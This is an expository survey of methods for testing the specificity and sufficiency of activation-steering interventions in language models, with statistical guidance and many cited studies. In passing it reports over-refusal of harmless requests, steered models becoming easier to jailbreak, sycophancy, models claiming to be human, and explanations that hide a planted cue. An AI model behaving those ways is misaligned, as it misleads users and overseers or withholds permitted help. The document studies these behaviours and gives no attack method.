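Factual questions about cities have agreed answers, but steering usually targets something vaguer, such as bias or a political outlook, so it is harder to say what should stay fixed.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure what else steering changes. The company's researchers took 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, and steered with each at strengths from −20 to 20. Strengths between −5 and 5 looked safe when judged by an unrelated task, since none of the features significantly lowered the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge in that range.

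The result was different for related topics. Turning a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" up from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, a selectivity ratio of about 0.8, so the off-target effect was larger. A feature for anti-abortion views raised anti-abortion answers by 50% and anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, a ratio of 2.3. The feature that was supposed to be about immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

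Like any specificity test, these comparisons test a feature together with its label, which an automated method had assigned from the texts where the feature was active. If the first feature's label had been "awareness of prejudice", its effect on age bias would not have counted as off-target. Anthropic also found that two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories tested. These broad effects are not off-target, because the labels predict them.

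The figures are also fairly rough. The researchers estimated each probability from ten samples per question, used only multiple-choice tests, and studied 29 features out of millions.

Later work has found the same pattern more widely. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to two models, targeting refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on many other behaviours. Earlier studies of refusal had usually checked for side effects with tests of truthfulness or reasoning. Siu and colleagues found mostly small changes on these tests, but more notable ones in social behaviours, such as uncritically agreeing with the user and claiming to be human. A researcher who ran only the usual checks could have wrongly concluded that her edit was specific.

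They also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the ones the direction was meant for. This often cut side effects sharply for a small loss of effectiveness, which is valuable to someone deploying the model. But it doesn't make the direction itself more specific, because it only turns steering off on many of the prompts where side effects would have appeared.

An intervention can also appear to succeed mostly because of its side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering meant to reduce social bias in models before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, steering suppressed stereotyped answers, as intended. Afterwards, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but aggregate scores hid the difference. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning crowds activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap.

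### General, control and robustness specificity

Some side effects appear only under unusual conditions. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) therefore divides specificity into three kinds. Its main example is over-refusal, where a chat model declines harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a request for help making a stage prop. Steering should reduce over-refusal without making the model comply with harmful requests.

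| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | Test when reducing over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Perplexity, general knowledge and mathematics |
| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | Refusal of harmful requests |
| Robustness | The same related behaviour when conditions change | Refusal of harmful requests in prompts designed to get round it |

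Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity and none tested robustness.

They then applied five steering methods to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. When they built the steering to preserve refusal of harmful requests, compliance with harmless ones rose by 4 to 32 percentage points on their main test. Accuracy on general knowledge changed by no more than 8 points in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method, and fell by 29 in the other. One model's mathematics score didn't change under any method, but it was already zero without steering. A comparison task can reveal damage only if the unedited model scores high enough for a drop to show.

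Control specificity also mostly held up, but robustness specificity did not. Goyal and Daumé found that steered models were consistently more vulnerable to prompts designed to get round their safeguards, even though the steering was meant to keep those safeguards intact. In their second use case, they steered models to make fewer claims that a source text doesn't support. Overall, these models again did well on ordinary tests but failed on robustness.

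One possible explanation is that the side effect was there all along but a yes-or-no readout hid it. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 0. A harmless request that it wrongly refuses scores 1, an openly harmful request scores 6, and a disguised harmful request scores 1.5. If steering lowers every score by 2, the model answers the harmless request and still refuses the openly harmful one, but it now complies with the disguised one. The edit was not specific, since it lowered all three scores equally. If that is what happened, a graded readout, such as the probability of refusing, might have revealed the change on ordinary prompts.

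### When the model itself mixes the concepts

All of these tests assume that the model represents the concepts separately, but it may not. Superposition makes some overlap likely. If a model uses the same directions for a city's country and its language, an edit that changes only one of them conflicts with how the model represents both. A perfect selectivity score would then be a sign that the edit was unfaithful to the model.

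Huang and colleagues anticipate this. They don't assume that a perfect score is possible and treat a failure to separate two attributes as a finding about how the model structures its knowledge. Their results give some support to this reply. Country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which had different training objectives. On a newer model, Sun and colleagues' method also learned very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude. When several methods fail on the same pair, the cause is more likely to be in the model than in the methods.

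However, a researcher who accepts this reply can claim only to have found a direction for country and language together, not for country alone.

Researchers can also use entanglement as an excuse for an edit that changes too much. If a model correctly places Geneva in Switzerland and Lyon in France, and correctly says that people speak French in both, it represents country and language separately somewhere, even if they overlap where the researcher made the edit. Editing at another layer may work better. When Huang and colleagues used MDAS to look for a country feature in Llama2-7B, the Iso score for MDAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

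It may be better to compare an intervention's side effects with those of a prompt that changes the same concept than with zero. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that prompting and steering had comparable off-target effects on answers about abortion and immigration. Some of the spillover may therefore come from associations the model already has. If a prompt describing an opponent of abortion moves immigration answers by 20 points, a steering edit that moves them by 21.6 is nearly as specific as the prompt. If the prompt moves them by only 2, most of the spillover comes from the edit.

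Subject number is an easier case. The researcher can replace "author" with "authors" in many sentences, record what else changes in the model's predictions, and then run her edit and compare the results. This gives her a list of expected consequences based on the model's behavior rather than her own judgement. The list is imperfect because a new word can bring its own associations, so she needs many different nouns to average them out.

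## Specificity of direction: comparison with control interventions

Suppose the plural direction makes "are" more likely and leaves the sentence's tense and the object's number unchanged. The effect may still not depend on this particular direction. The model may produce "are" whenever something disturbs it, in which case almost any vector of the same length would flip the verb. To find out, the researcher repeats the experiment with control directions, which carry no information about number.

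### Four kinds of control

A random direction is the easiest control to make. Suppose a researcher has a vector that she thinks represents grammatical number in BERT. She draws 768 numbers from a normal distribution and rescales the resulting vector to the length of her own. If the random vector switches the verb between singular and plural just as often, she has no reason to attribute the effect to grammatical number.

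Outperforming a random direction is an easy test to pass. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.036 in BERT. A random direction therefore overlaps very little with the direction for any concept the model represents, and a direction for almost anything that bears on the verb would outperform it.

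Activations also vary much more along some directions than others, and later layers may respond more to changes along the high-variance directions. She can allow for this by drawing her random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations at that site. If the plural direction also has a larger effect than these controls, its effect isn't just due to activations varying a lot along it.

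A stricter control uses the same fitting procedure as the real direction. The researcher keeps the same sentences, labels them singular or plural at random, and recomputes the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The labels no longer carry information about number, so any consistent effect of the resulting directions would have to come from the sentences or the procedure.

Shuffling the labels breaks their correlation with number, but also with anything that was correlated with number. If her direction partly represents groups of people, it can therefore beat the shuffled directions even if that part causes the whole effect. She also needs to compare it with a direction for the related concept. For example, she could fit one to singular sentences only, some about groups ("the team") and some about objects. If that direction flips the verb as effectively as hers does, she can't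 attribute the effect to number.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with the direction for one behaviour and measured the effect on six others. The seven behaviours included refusal and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The cosine between two directions only modestly predicted these cross-effects, so researchers still need to measure them even when two directions are nearly perpendicular. The steering directions also did much better than random and shuffled-label controls.

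### Turning the comparison into a test

Let E be the effect of the real direction and E₁, …, E_B the effects of B control directions on the same sentences. The excess is E minus the controls' average. The proportion of controls that do at least as well gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls with an effect of at least E) / (B + 1)

With B controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.17 for 5 controls and 0.048 for 20.

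The choice of sentences also adds uncertainty, which more controls won't reduce. The researcher can estimate it with a bootstrap, which means repeatedly resampling her sentences with replacement and recomputing the excess each time. The real direction and the controls need the same resampled sentences, because some sentences are easy to flip with any edit.

Testing many concepts and layers makes chance successes likely. With 50 concepts and 12 layers there are 600 tests, and about 30 will pass at a threshold of 0.05 even if no direction has a specific effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000083 here. Reaching that threshold requires at least 11,999 controls for every test. A researcher who reports only the best layer for each concept needs fewer controls if she gives them the same advantage, by measuring each control at all 12 layers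 and keeping its largest effect. That leaves 50 tests, and 999 controls are enough for each.

The controls must also match the real direction in size, and equal length is not always the right match. Some directions disturb a model's predictions far more than others of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match the disturbance itself. They measure it on unrelated prompts by the KL divergence, which is zero if steering leaves the next-word probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. For a small multiplier c it is approximately

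KL ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, the first direction gets half the multiplier.

Luo and colleagues tested a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, with 320 controls of each of three kinds. The real direction shifted the logit difference by 4.23 on average. They set the significance threshold at 0.01 and used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any corrected value that is below the one before it to match.

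| Control | Effect that 95% of controls stay below | Controls that beat the real direction | Corrected p | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight directions of greatest variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The direction beat both kinds of random control but not the shuffled labels. An earlier run with 100 controls could not have passed, because its smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. The choice of control also matters, since the table shows that an effect of 3 would stand out against random directions but not against the other two controls.

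The last column complicates the failure. All four shuffled directions that beat the real one had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were close to being the same direction. Luo and colleagues shuffled by choosing at random which example in each pair counted as positive. To see why this can preserve the direction, suppose every plural sentence differed from its singular partner by exactly the same vector d. However she flipped the pairs, the average would be some multiple of d, and rescaling it to full size would give back d or −d (unless the flips cancelled exactly). In general, the spread of the cosines is approximately

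sd(cos) ≈ √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

where dᵢ is the difference within pair i and u is the real direction scaled to length one. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them won't necessarily help. A consistent concept produces differences that mostly lie along u, so its shuffled controls resemble it most.

A direction can therefore fail to outperform shuffled-label controls either because the fitting procedure produces the effect or because the controls contain the concept. In Luo and colleagues' data, the effect of a shuffled-label direction increased with its cosine similarity to the real direction (rank correlation 0.94). All the controls caused the same overall disturbance, so this pattern is some evidence that the direction itself matters. Luo and colleagues keep their negative verdict but recommend reporting the cosines beside the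 p-value.

They also required the seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions to beat the controls, to check that the direction doesn't work only on average. The direction failed this test against all three kinds of controls. A direction for switching from English to French passed a similar test in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so passing is possible.

### When a shuffled direction does most of the work

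Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used these controls to study how models explain their answers. He gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing the endorsed option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. He wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue.

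For each pair of options, he fitted a direction separating prompts that named one from prompts that named the other. These directions predicted the differences between held-out activations with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97. He then made two edits at the end of the question: an ablation that erased the direction, and an interchange with a run where the expert named the other option. Neither edit requires choosing a strength. He measured the resulting shift in the first word of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the shift produced by changing the expert's choice in the prompt.

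In early work on 35 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the real cue direction had an effect of −0.0019 (95% interval −0.0089 to 0.0045). Erasing a shuffled-label direction, which carries no information about the cue, appeared to have an effect about five times as large (−0.0094), with an interval that excluded zero. This difference largely disappeared on 194 held-out questions. There, the real direction's effect was 0.0000, the shuffled directions' effects averaged −0.0019, and all the intervals included zero. The sounder conclusion for this model is that erasing the cue direction had no detectable effect.

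Llama-3.2-3B gives a better test because its effect was clearly above zero, at 0.0028 on 335 held-out questions. The effect exceeded that of covariance-matched random directions in all three runs, but shuffled-label directions reproduced 61–76% of it. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance to call an effect specific only if the upper end of the interval for this share was below 50%, so the direction did not meet his criterion. If he had used only the random control, the effect would have seemed specific.

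Luo and colleagues' result suggests that some of the 61–76% could also come from shuffled directions that still contain the cue. Erasing along v and erasing along −v are the same operation, so a shuffled direction can reproduce the effect even when it points the opposite way. If the model responded linearly, erasing a direction with cosine c to the real one would reproduce about c² of the real effect, plus whatever the rest of the direction contributed. In Luo and colleagues' shuffled controls, c² averaged about a third. Eftekharizadeh shuffled differently, so this figure may not apply there. The cosines between Eftekharizadeh's shuffled and real directions would help to show whether the shuffled ones still contain the cue.

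The study also shows why matching the lengths of the control and real directions isn't enough for ablation. Erasing a unit direction v̂ removes v̂·h, which might be 2 for one direction and 0.1 for another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled and real directions removed similar amounts, so a difference in size doesn't explain the failure. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component instead of erasing it, but the real edits were about three times as large as the shuffled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones, and the effect was only 0.0005.

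Interchange interventions on whole components need a different control, a source run that carries the wrong value. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, and the readout moved by 0.194. When he used a source run in which the expert named the other option, it moved by 0.189. If the copied cue were responsible, the two shifts should have differed. He traced the effect to misaligned token positions, and after he corrected them, the difference between sources was indistinguishable from zero.

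These failures don't show that explanations are unaffected by the cue. Eftekharizadeh chose each layer by how well he could decode the cue there, which kept him from choosing layers based on whether the edit worked. This led him to layers 2 and 3, near the input, but the explanation may depend on the cue elsewhere in the model.

### Comparing a steering vector with known features

A researcher could also test directly whether a steering vector contains the concept's representation, without measuring behaviour. Shukla did this in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, a paper on the ICML 2026 programme, by using sparse autoencoders to break vectors into features. If a vector encodes a concept, the feature for that concept should be among the largest. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right feature was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time,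 and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after a Bonferroni correction.

0.4% of 950 concepts is about four. If an autoencoder had 16,000 features, a random set of 20 would contain the right one about 0.125% of the time, or for roughly one concept in 950. The vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

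This result is damaging only if those features are a fair standard, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are. The *MIB* benchmark had already found sparse-autoencoder features no better than ordinary neurons for locating concepts. An autoencoder may also split a concept across many features, so that none of them ranks highly, or the feature's label may be wrong. Some concepts may not be single directions, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) reviews proposals that represent them as circles, polytopes or ordered sets of vectors.

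Being nearly perpendicular to a feature is also weak evidence that a vector doesn't work through that feature. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that steering vectors kept 95–100% of their effect when perturbed at right angles, and proves that behaviour at a single layer can't determine a unique vector. Suppose f is the concept's feature and w is a perpendicular direction of equal length that later layers ignore. Then f and f + 10w have the same effect, though the cosine between them is about 0.1. A steering vector may also mix in other concepts, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* proposes for differences between activations in general.

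Shukla's standard would be more convincing with two checks: steering with the concept's own feature to see whether the behaviour follows, and adding a known feature to a realistic vector to see whether the decomposition recovers it. If both worked, recovery of 0.4% would be strong evidence that steering vectors don't act through the features for their concepts. If either failed, the autoencoder may be the reason recovery is so low.

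Shukla also found that vectors from analytical methods, which don't use gradient training, aligned with some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. This finding depends less on whether the right feature exists. If the formatting differed between the two sets of examples, a shuffled-label control wouldn't reveal that a vector had picked up formatting, because shuffling the labels removes the formatting difference too. A control direction fitted to the formatting alone might reveal it.

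### Concepts and favoured answers

The related concept that is hardest to rule out may be the probability the model assigns to an answer. If a model usually gets questions right, the correct answers are mostly also the ones to which it assigns high probability, so a direction fitted to "correct minus wrong" could represent either correctness or probability.

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions supposedly for correctness, safety or social bias mainly follow the model's own preferences. They call all the continuations that lead to an answer its "basin", and their total probability its "mass". They hypothesize that these directions represent differences in mass, and test this by separating questions where the correct answer has more mass ("alignment") from questions where the wrong one does ("conflict").

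Their first experiments used probes on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models. All the probes learned to score correct answers above wrong ones, but some trained on aligned questions and others on conflicting ones. The researchers then used the probes to choose answers to new questions from three datasets. The baseline was to choose the answer whose text had the highest average log probability. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the aligned probes did better than the baseline and the conflict probes did worse.

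Yu and colleagues trained other probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to prefer the more probable of the two. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. A probe can therefore seem to detect correctness without being trained on any correct answers.

On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, probes for a small Qwen2.5 model chose correct answers 79% of the time after aligned training and 71% after conflict training. This result fits less well with the explanation that the probes simply learned to favour improbable answers. Such probes should have scored much lower than 71%, unless nearly all the sampled answers to most questions agreed. Some information about correctness may therefore have survived conflict training.

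The steering experiments used only Gemma-3-4B-PT, with one dataset on social bias (BBQ) and another on safety (SafetyBench). The steering vector was the average "correct minus wrong" difference over aligned questions, added at ten strengths. It raised the correct answer's log probability more than the wrong answer's when the model already favoured the correct answer, but had the opposite effect when the model favoured the wrong one. In Qwen2.5-7B, pairs with a weaker preference (a smaller gap in probability mass) gave shorter and less consistent differences. Vectors built from pairs with smaller gaps also had weaker effects, though giving the vectors equal length removed much of this disparity.

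This reversal is evidence against the claim that adding the vector adds correctness, but it is weaker evidence that no direction for correctness exists. The vector came entirely from questions where correct answers were also favoured, so it may have mixed the two properties. Yu and colleagues also do not report steering with random directions. An edit that made the model more confident in general would produce the same reversal by helping whichever answer the model already preferred. If a random direction had the same effect, that would show that the reversal depended little on the direction of the fitted vector.

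The two accounts make different predictions for vectors that Yu and colleagues did not use for steering.

| Vector built from | Test question | If it represents correctness | If it represents the model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct minus wrong, equal mass | Model favours the wrong answer | Correct answer gains | Little effect |
| Correct minus wrong, wrong answer favoured | Model favours the correct answer | Correct answer gains | Wrong answer gains |
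| Favoured minus unfavoured, both wrong | Model favours the correct answer | Little effect | Correct answer gains |

A defender of the ordinary account could reply that the direction represents what the model believes is correct, so strengthening it should favour the wrong answer when the model is mistaken. A researcher could separate belief from preference by asking the model to answer wrongly on purpose. The model would then favour an answer that it presumably still represents as false. Strengthening the direction should make that answer more likely if the direction represents preference, and the true answer more likely if it represents belief.

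Other studies find that directions can favour an answer or its label. *What Does Activation Steering Control? (2026)* compared steering directions with five random directions of equal length, using the same five for each way of encoding the answers. The steering directions' standardised excess over the random ones averaged 4.94 with the original encoding and about zero with the encoding reversed. A large excess in one format therefore didn't show that the direction worked through the concept in general.

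*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models (2026)* tests edits meant to repair a model's reasoning on rules that the model already handles well. An edit that repairs the reasoning should leave those answers unchanged, but one that favours a label will make some of them wrong. The paper finds that localised steering often biases the model towards a label on every rule. Similarly, if the researcher's edit is meant to make plural subjects singular, she can test it on sentences like "If the author ___ to resign tomorrow", where the subject is already singular but formal English still uses "were". A direction that only favours singular verb forms would wrongly push the model towards "was".

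## Sufficiency: how large an effect has to be

Even if the plural direction passes its control tests, steering with it may leave the model preferring "is" nearly every time. The effect is then real and specific, but too small to show that the model uses this direction to choose its verbs.

### Three meanings of "sufficient"

The sufficiency condition requires an effect large enough to support the researcher's claim. A small effect is enough to show that a direction influences the verb. If the claim is that the direction mainly determines the verb, changing the direction should produce most of the difference between the model's responses to singular and plural subjects.

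Causal sufficiency means that the intervention alone produces the behaviour in a sentence that would not otherwise show it. A circuit is sufficient if it still performs the task after researchers ablate the rest of the model.

Judea Pearl expressed causal sufficiency as a probability. When the cause X and the effect Y are both yes-or-no variables, the probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

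Y_{X=1} is the value Y would take if someone set X to 1. The formula therefore considers only cases where cause and effect are both absent, and gives the chance that introducing the cause would produce the effect. If X never prevents Y and nothing confounds the two, this equals

PS = [P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)] / [1 − P(Y=1 | X=0)]

Let X be steering and Y a preference for "are". In the earlier example, where steering raised the share of sentences with "are" from 20% to 60%, the second formula gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If steering also switched the original 20% back to "is", the true value is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so it is safer to count the switches from "is" to "are" directly.

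An edit can have a small effect but a high probability of sufficiency, or the reverse. If every sentence starts with a logit difference of −0.1 and steering adds 0.2, every verb flips and the probability of sufficiency is 1, but the probability of "are" rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%. If steering instead adds 4 to sentences that start at −5, the probability of "are" rises from 0.7% to 27%, but no verb flips. Reporting only the share of flipped verbs would make the weaker edit look stronger.

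### Why a significant effect can be negligible

A significance test checks whether the average effect differs from zero, and with enough sentences it can detect almost any effect. Suppose steering raises the logit difference by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between sentences. With 100 sentences the standard error is 0.02, so the effect is indistinguishable from zero. Increasing the sample to 10,000 sentences reduces the standard error to 0.002, which puts the same effect ten standard errors from zero. In both cases, steering moves an evenly balanced choice from 50% to 50.5%.

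Eftekharizadeh found that erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B had an effect clearly above zero. But even if the direction had passed the shuffled-label test, it would have accounted for only about 0.3% of the cue's influence.

According to Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E4 — Effect Magnitude*, the common failure is to report that an effect is significant without giving its absolute size. The criterion requires a component to account for at least 10% of the model's logit difference to be included in the main mechanism, and classes anything under 5% as a minor contributor. These cut-offs are conventions, but they prevent a researcher from describing two attention heads as equally central when removing one reduces the logit difference by 3% and removing the other reduces it by 60%.

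Small effects can matter too. Psychologists have defended them because they accumulate over time or across large populations. *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* warns that the field now risks accepting every effect as potentially important, and asks researchers to explain why a particular effect matters. If an intervention pushes a model slightly towards politeness at every word, the effect might add up over a long answer, or the model might correct for it as it writes. The researcher can find out which happens by measuring the politeness of whole answers.

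### Yardsticks

An effect of 0.6 logits means little until the researcher compares it with something. At a minimum, it should exceed the noise floor, the smallest change her measurements can distinguish from no change. If a judge scores generated text, she can estimate the noise floor by generating the unsteered answers twice and comparing the scores. A stricter requirement is that the effect exceed the average effect of control directions.

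The best yardstick for a claim about how the model ordinarily works is the difference between natural inputs with and without the concept. Suppose the average logit difference is −3 for singular subjects and +3 for plural ones, which makes a natural gap of 6. With a noise floor of 0.05 and an average control effect of 0.2, the effect of 0.6 is twelve times the first and three times the second, but only a tenth of the natural gap. The general formula for the share recovered is

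share = (R_edited − R_without) / (R_with − R_without)

where R_without and R_with are the average readouts on natural inputs without and with the concept, and R_edited is the average after she edits the inputs without it.

For subject number, a researcher can obtain a clean natural gap by replacing "author" with "authors". Polite and rude prompts usually differ in length, topic and formality as well, so the gap between them may overstate the effect of politeness. A direction's 40% share of that gap may then understate its importance.

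An effect reported as a share should also be given in absolute terms. In the best-known example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On such sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by 3.56 on average. When they ablated everything outside their circuit of 26 attention heads, the difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

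A circuit that keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56 has a difference of 3.10, which gives the correct name odds of about 22 to 1 over the other. If the full model's difference had been only 0.05, keeping 87% of it would give a difference of 0.04 and odds of 1.04 to 1, and there would have been almost no behaviour to explain. Mechanistic Validity, which uses the same pair of numbers, therefore asks researchers to report the circuit's score, the full model's score and the ratio between them. It also asks for the ablation method, and cites 2024 work by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders that found the 87% changes substantially under other methods or prompts.

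The 87% compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the full model gave 3.56 on every sentence, a circuit that gave 5.56 on half of them and 1.56 on the other half would score 100%. The researcher should also compute the share for individual sentences, at least where the natural gap is large enough to divide by.

### Prompting as a yardstick

The obvious alternative to steering a model toward a concept such as politeness is to ask for it in the prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting for 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the overall score was their harmonic mean. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions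 and reported scores on the other half.

They also used AUROC to measure how well each method detects the concept in a text. AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages over both models, with a dash where the method does not detect concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
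| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A difference of means detected concepts slightly better than prompting did, but its steering score was only 27% of prompting's. The linear probe detected them almost as well, but its steering score was only 11% of prompting's. Detection accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of how well steering along the same direction works.

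However, these scores depend on more than effect size. The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so an answer full of the concept scores zero if it ignores the instruction. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made models follow instructions less well. A low score can therefore mean that the direction hardly affects the concept, or that it affects the concept strongly but damages the answer, and readers need the separate ratings to tell which.

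Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoder features had done badly because they were poorly labelled. They relabelled features with users' tags from Stack Exchange posts, kept up to 50 of the best feature-tag matches, and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B at two layers. On several of the eleven forums, the features scored about as well as the LoRA baseline, though still below prompting. The labelling method was tuned on only one layer but also worked on the other.

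The LoRA scores aren't fully comparable, because they come from the original benchmark's concepts rather than the new ones. Prompting also scored better on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier concepts alone would not explain why steering had nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for the concept itself. But they selected the most promising features, so their result shows that some features have large effects, not that a typical one does. A weak effect may come from using the wrong direction for the concept, which is worth checking before concluding that the model makes little use of the concept.

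A direction can represent its concept even if intervening on it changes behaviour far less than prompting does. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the model was trained to follow instructions. A prompt can also act on many layers and directions at once. Prompting therefore shows roughly how much of the behaviour the model can produce. That is the right standard for choosing a way to control a chatbot, but for a claim about representation, the gap in behaviour between natural inputs is usually fairer.

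### How to claim that there is no effect

A non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect, because a small or noisy experiment will produce one even when the effect is large. To claim that a direction does nothing of consequence, the researcher first has to decide on the smallest effect of interest, Δ, below which she would treat the effect as too small to matter. She then tries to reject two hypotheses about the true average effect μ, which *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) writes out for differences between models:

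H₀₁: μ ≤ −Δ and H₀₂: μ ≥ +Δ

If she can reject both at the 5% level, the effect is smaller than Δ in either direction. This is an equivalence test, often called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". It amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

Suppose she sets Δ at 0.3 logits. The table shows three possible results.

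| Average effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Smaller than Δ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.44 to 0.54 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.21 | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 to 0.13 | Yes | Yes |

The result in the top row is inconclusive, though many papers would report it as "no effect". The effect in the bottom row is statistically significant but too small to matter.

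The conclusion depends on Δ, so she needs a reason for her choice. *Response drift* used 5 percentage points and repeated the test with 3 and 7. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares linear and nonlinear probes across ten models, derived its bound from a tolerance for differences between layers. For the plural direction, a reasonable choice for Δ is a share of the natural gap. If she uses the 10% cut-off for belonging to the main mechanism, a natural gap of 6 gives a Δ of 0.6.

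Some researchers instead compute the bound from the data, as the smallest Δ that would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this. One effect, estimated at −0.088 standard deviations, had a bound of 0.174. The data exclude anything larger, but they don't establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand that 0.174 was negligible. The paper treats another result, with a bound of 0.427, as inconclusive. It also notes that its bounds hold only under the tested conditions and do not rule out a slow build-up of small effects over repeated use. A bound on steering likewise covers only the doses the researcher tried.

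A convincing null result also needs proof that the experiment could have found an effect. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, the answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara then ran the same procedure on a model fine-tuned to report such changes, which identified all 200 test runs correctly, so an insensitive test can't explain the null result.

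The bound still applies only to the readout that Ferrara chose, and an effect that is absent from one readout can be detectable in another. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

The edit may also have changed very little. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E1 — Intervention Reach* recommends measuring the activation at the edited site before and after. If a component was nearly inactive on the test sentences, ablating it would do almost nothing, whatever its role elsewhere. With steering, the researcher should compare the dose with the values the coordinate normally takes.

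### Lagged Coupling: an accurate probe with almost no leverage

That comparison matters for a null result from September 2026. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when during training a direction that a probe can read becomes usable for steering. The study covers six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four kinds of task with controlled answer formats. At each point, Xun trained a linear probe, added its unit-length direction, multiplied by λ, to the activations, and measured how much the correct answer's logit changed relative to that of its strongest competitor.

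The probes' AUROC was at least 0.990 on development data for every model from step 1,000 onwards. However, when Xun compared steering with random directions of the same length, the difference in effect was less than two standard deviations of the random effects in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Chance alone would produce about two larger differences if the random effects were normally distributed. Of the five that occurred, four were negative and came from the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one came from the largest model at step 8,000 and had disappeared by step 16,000.

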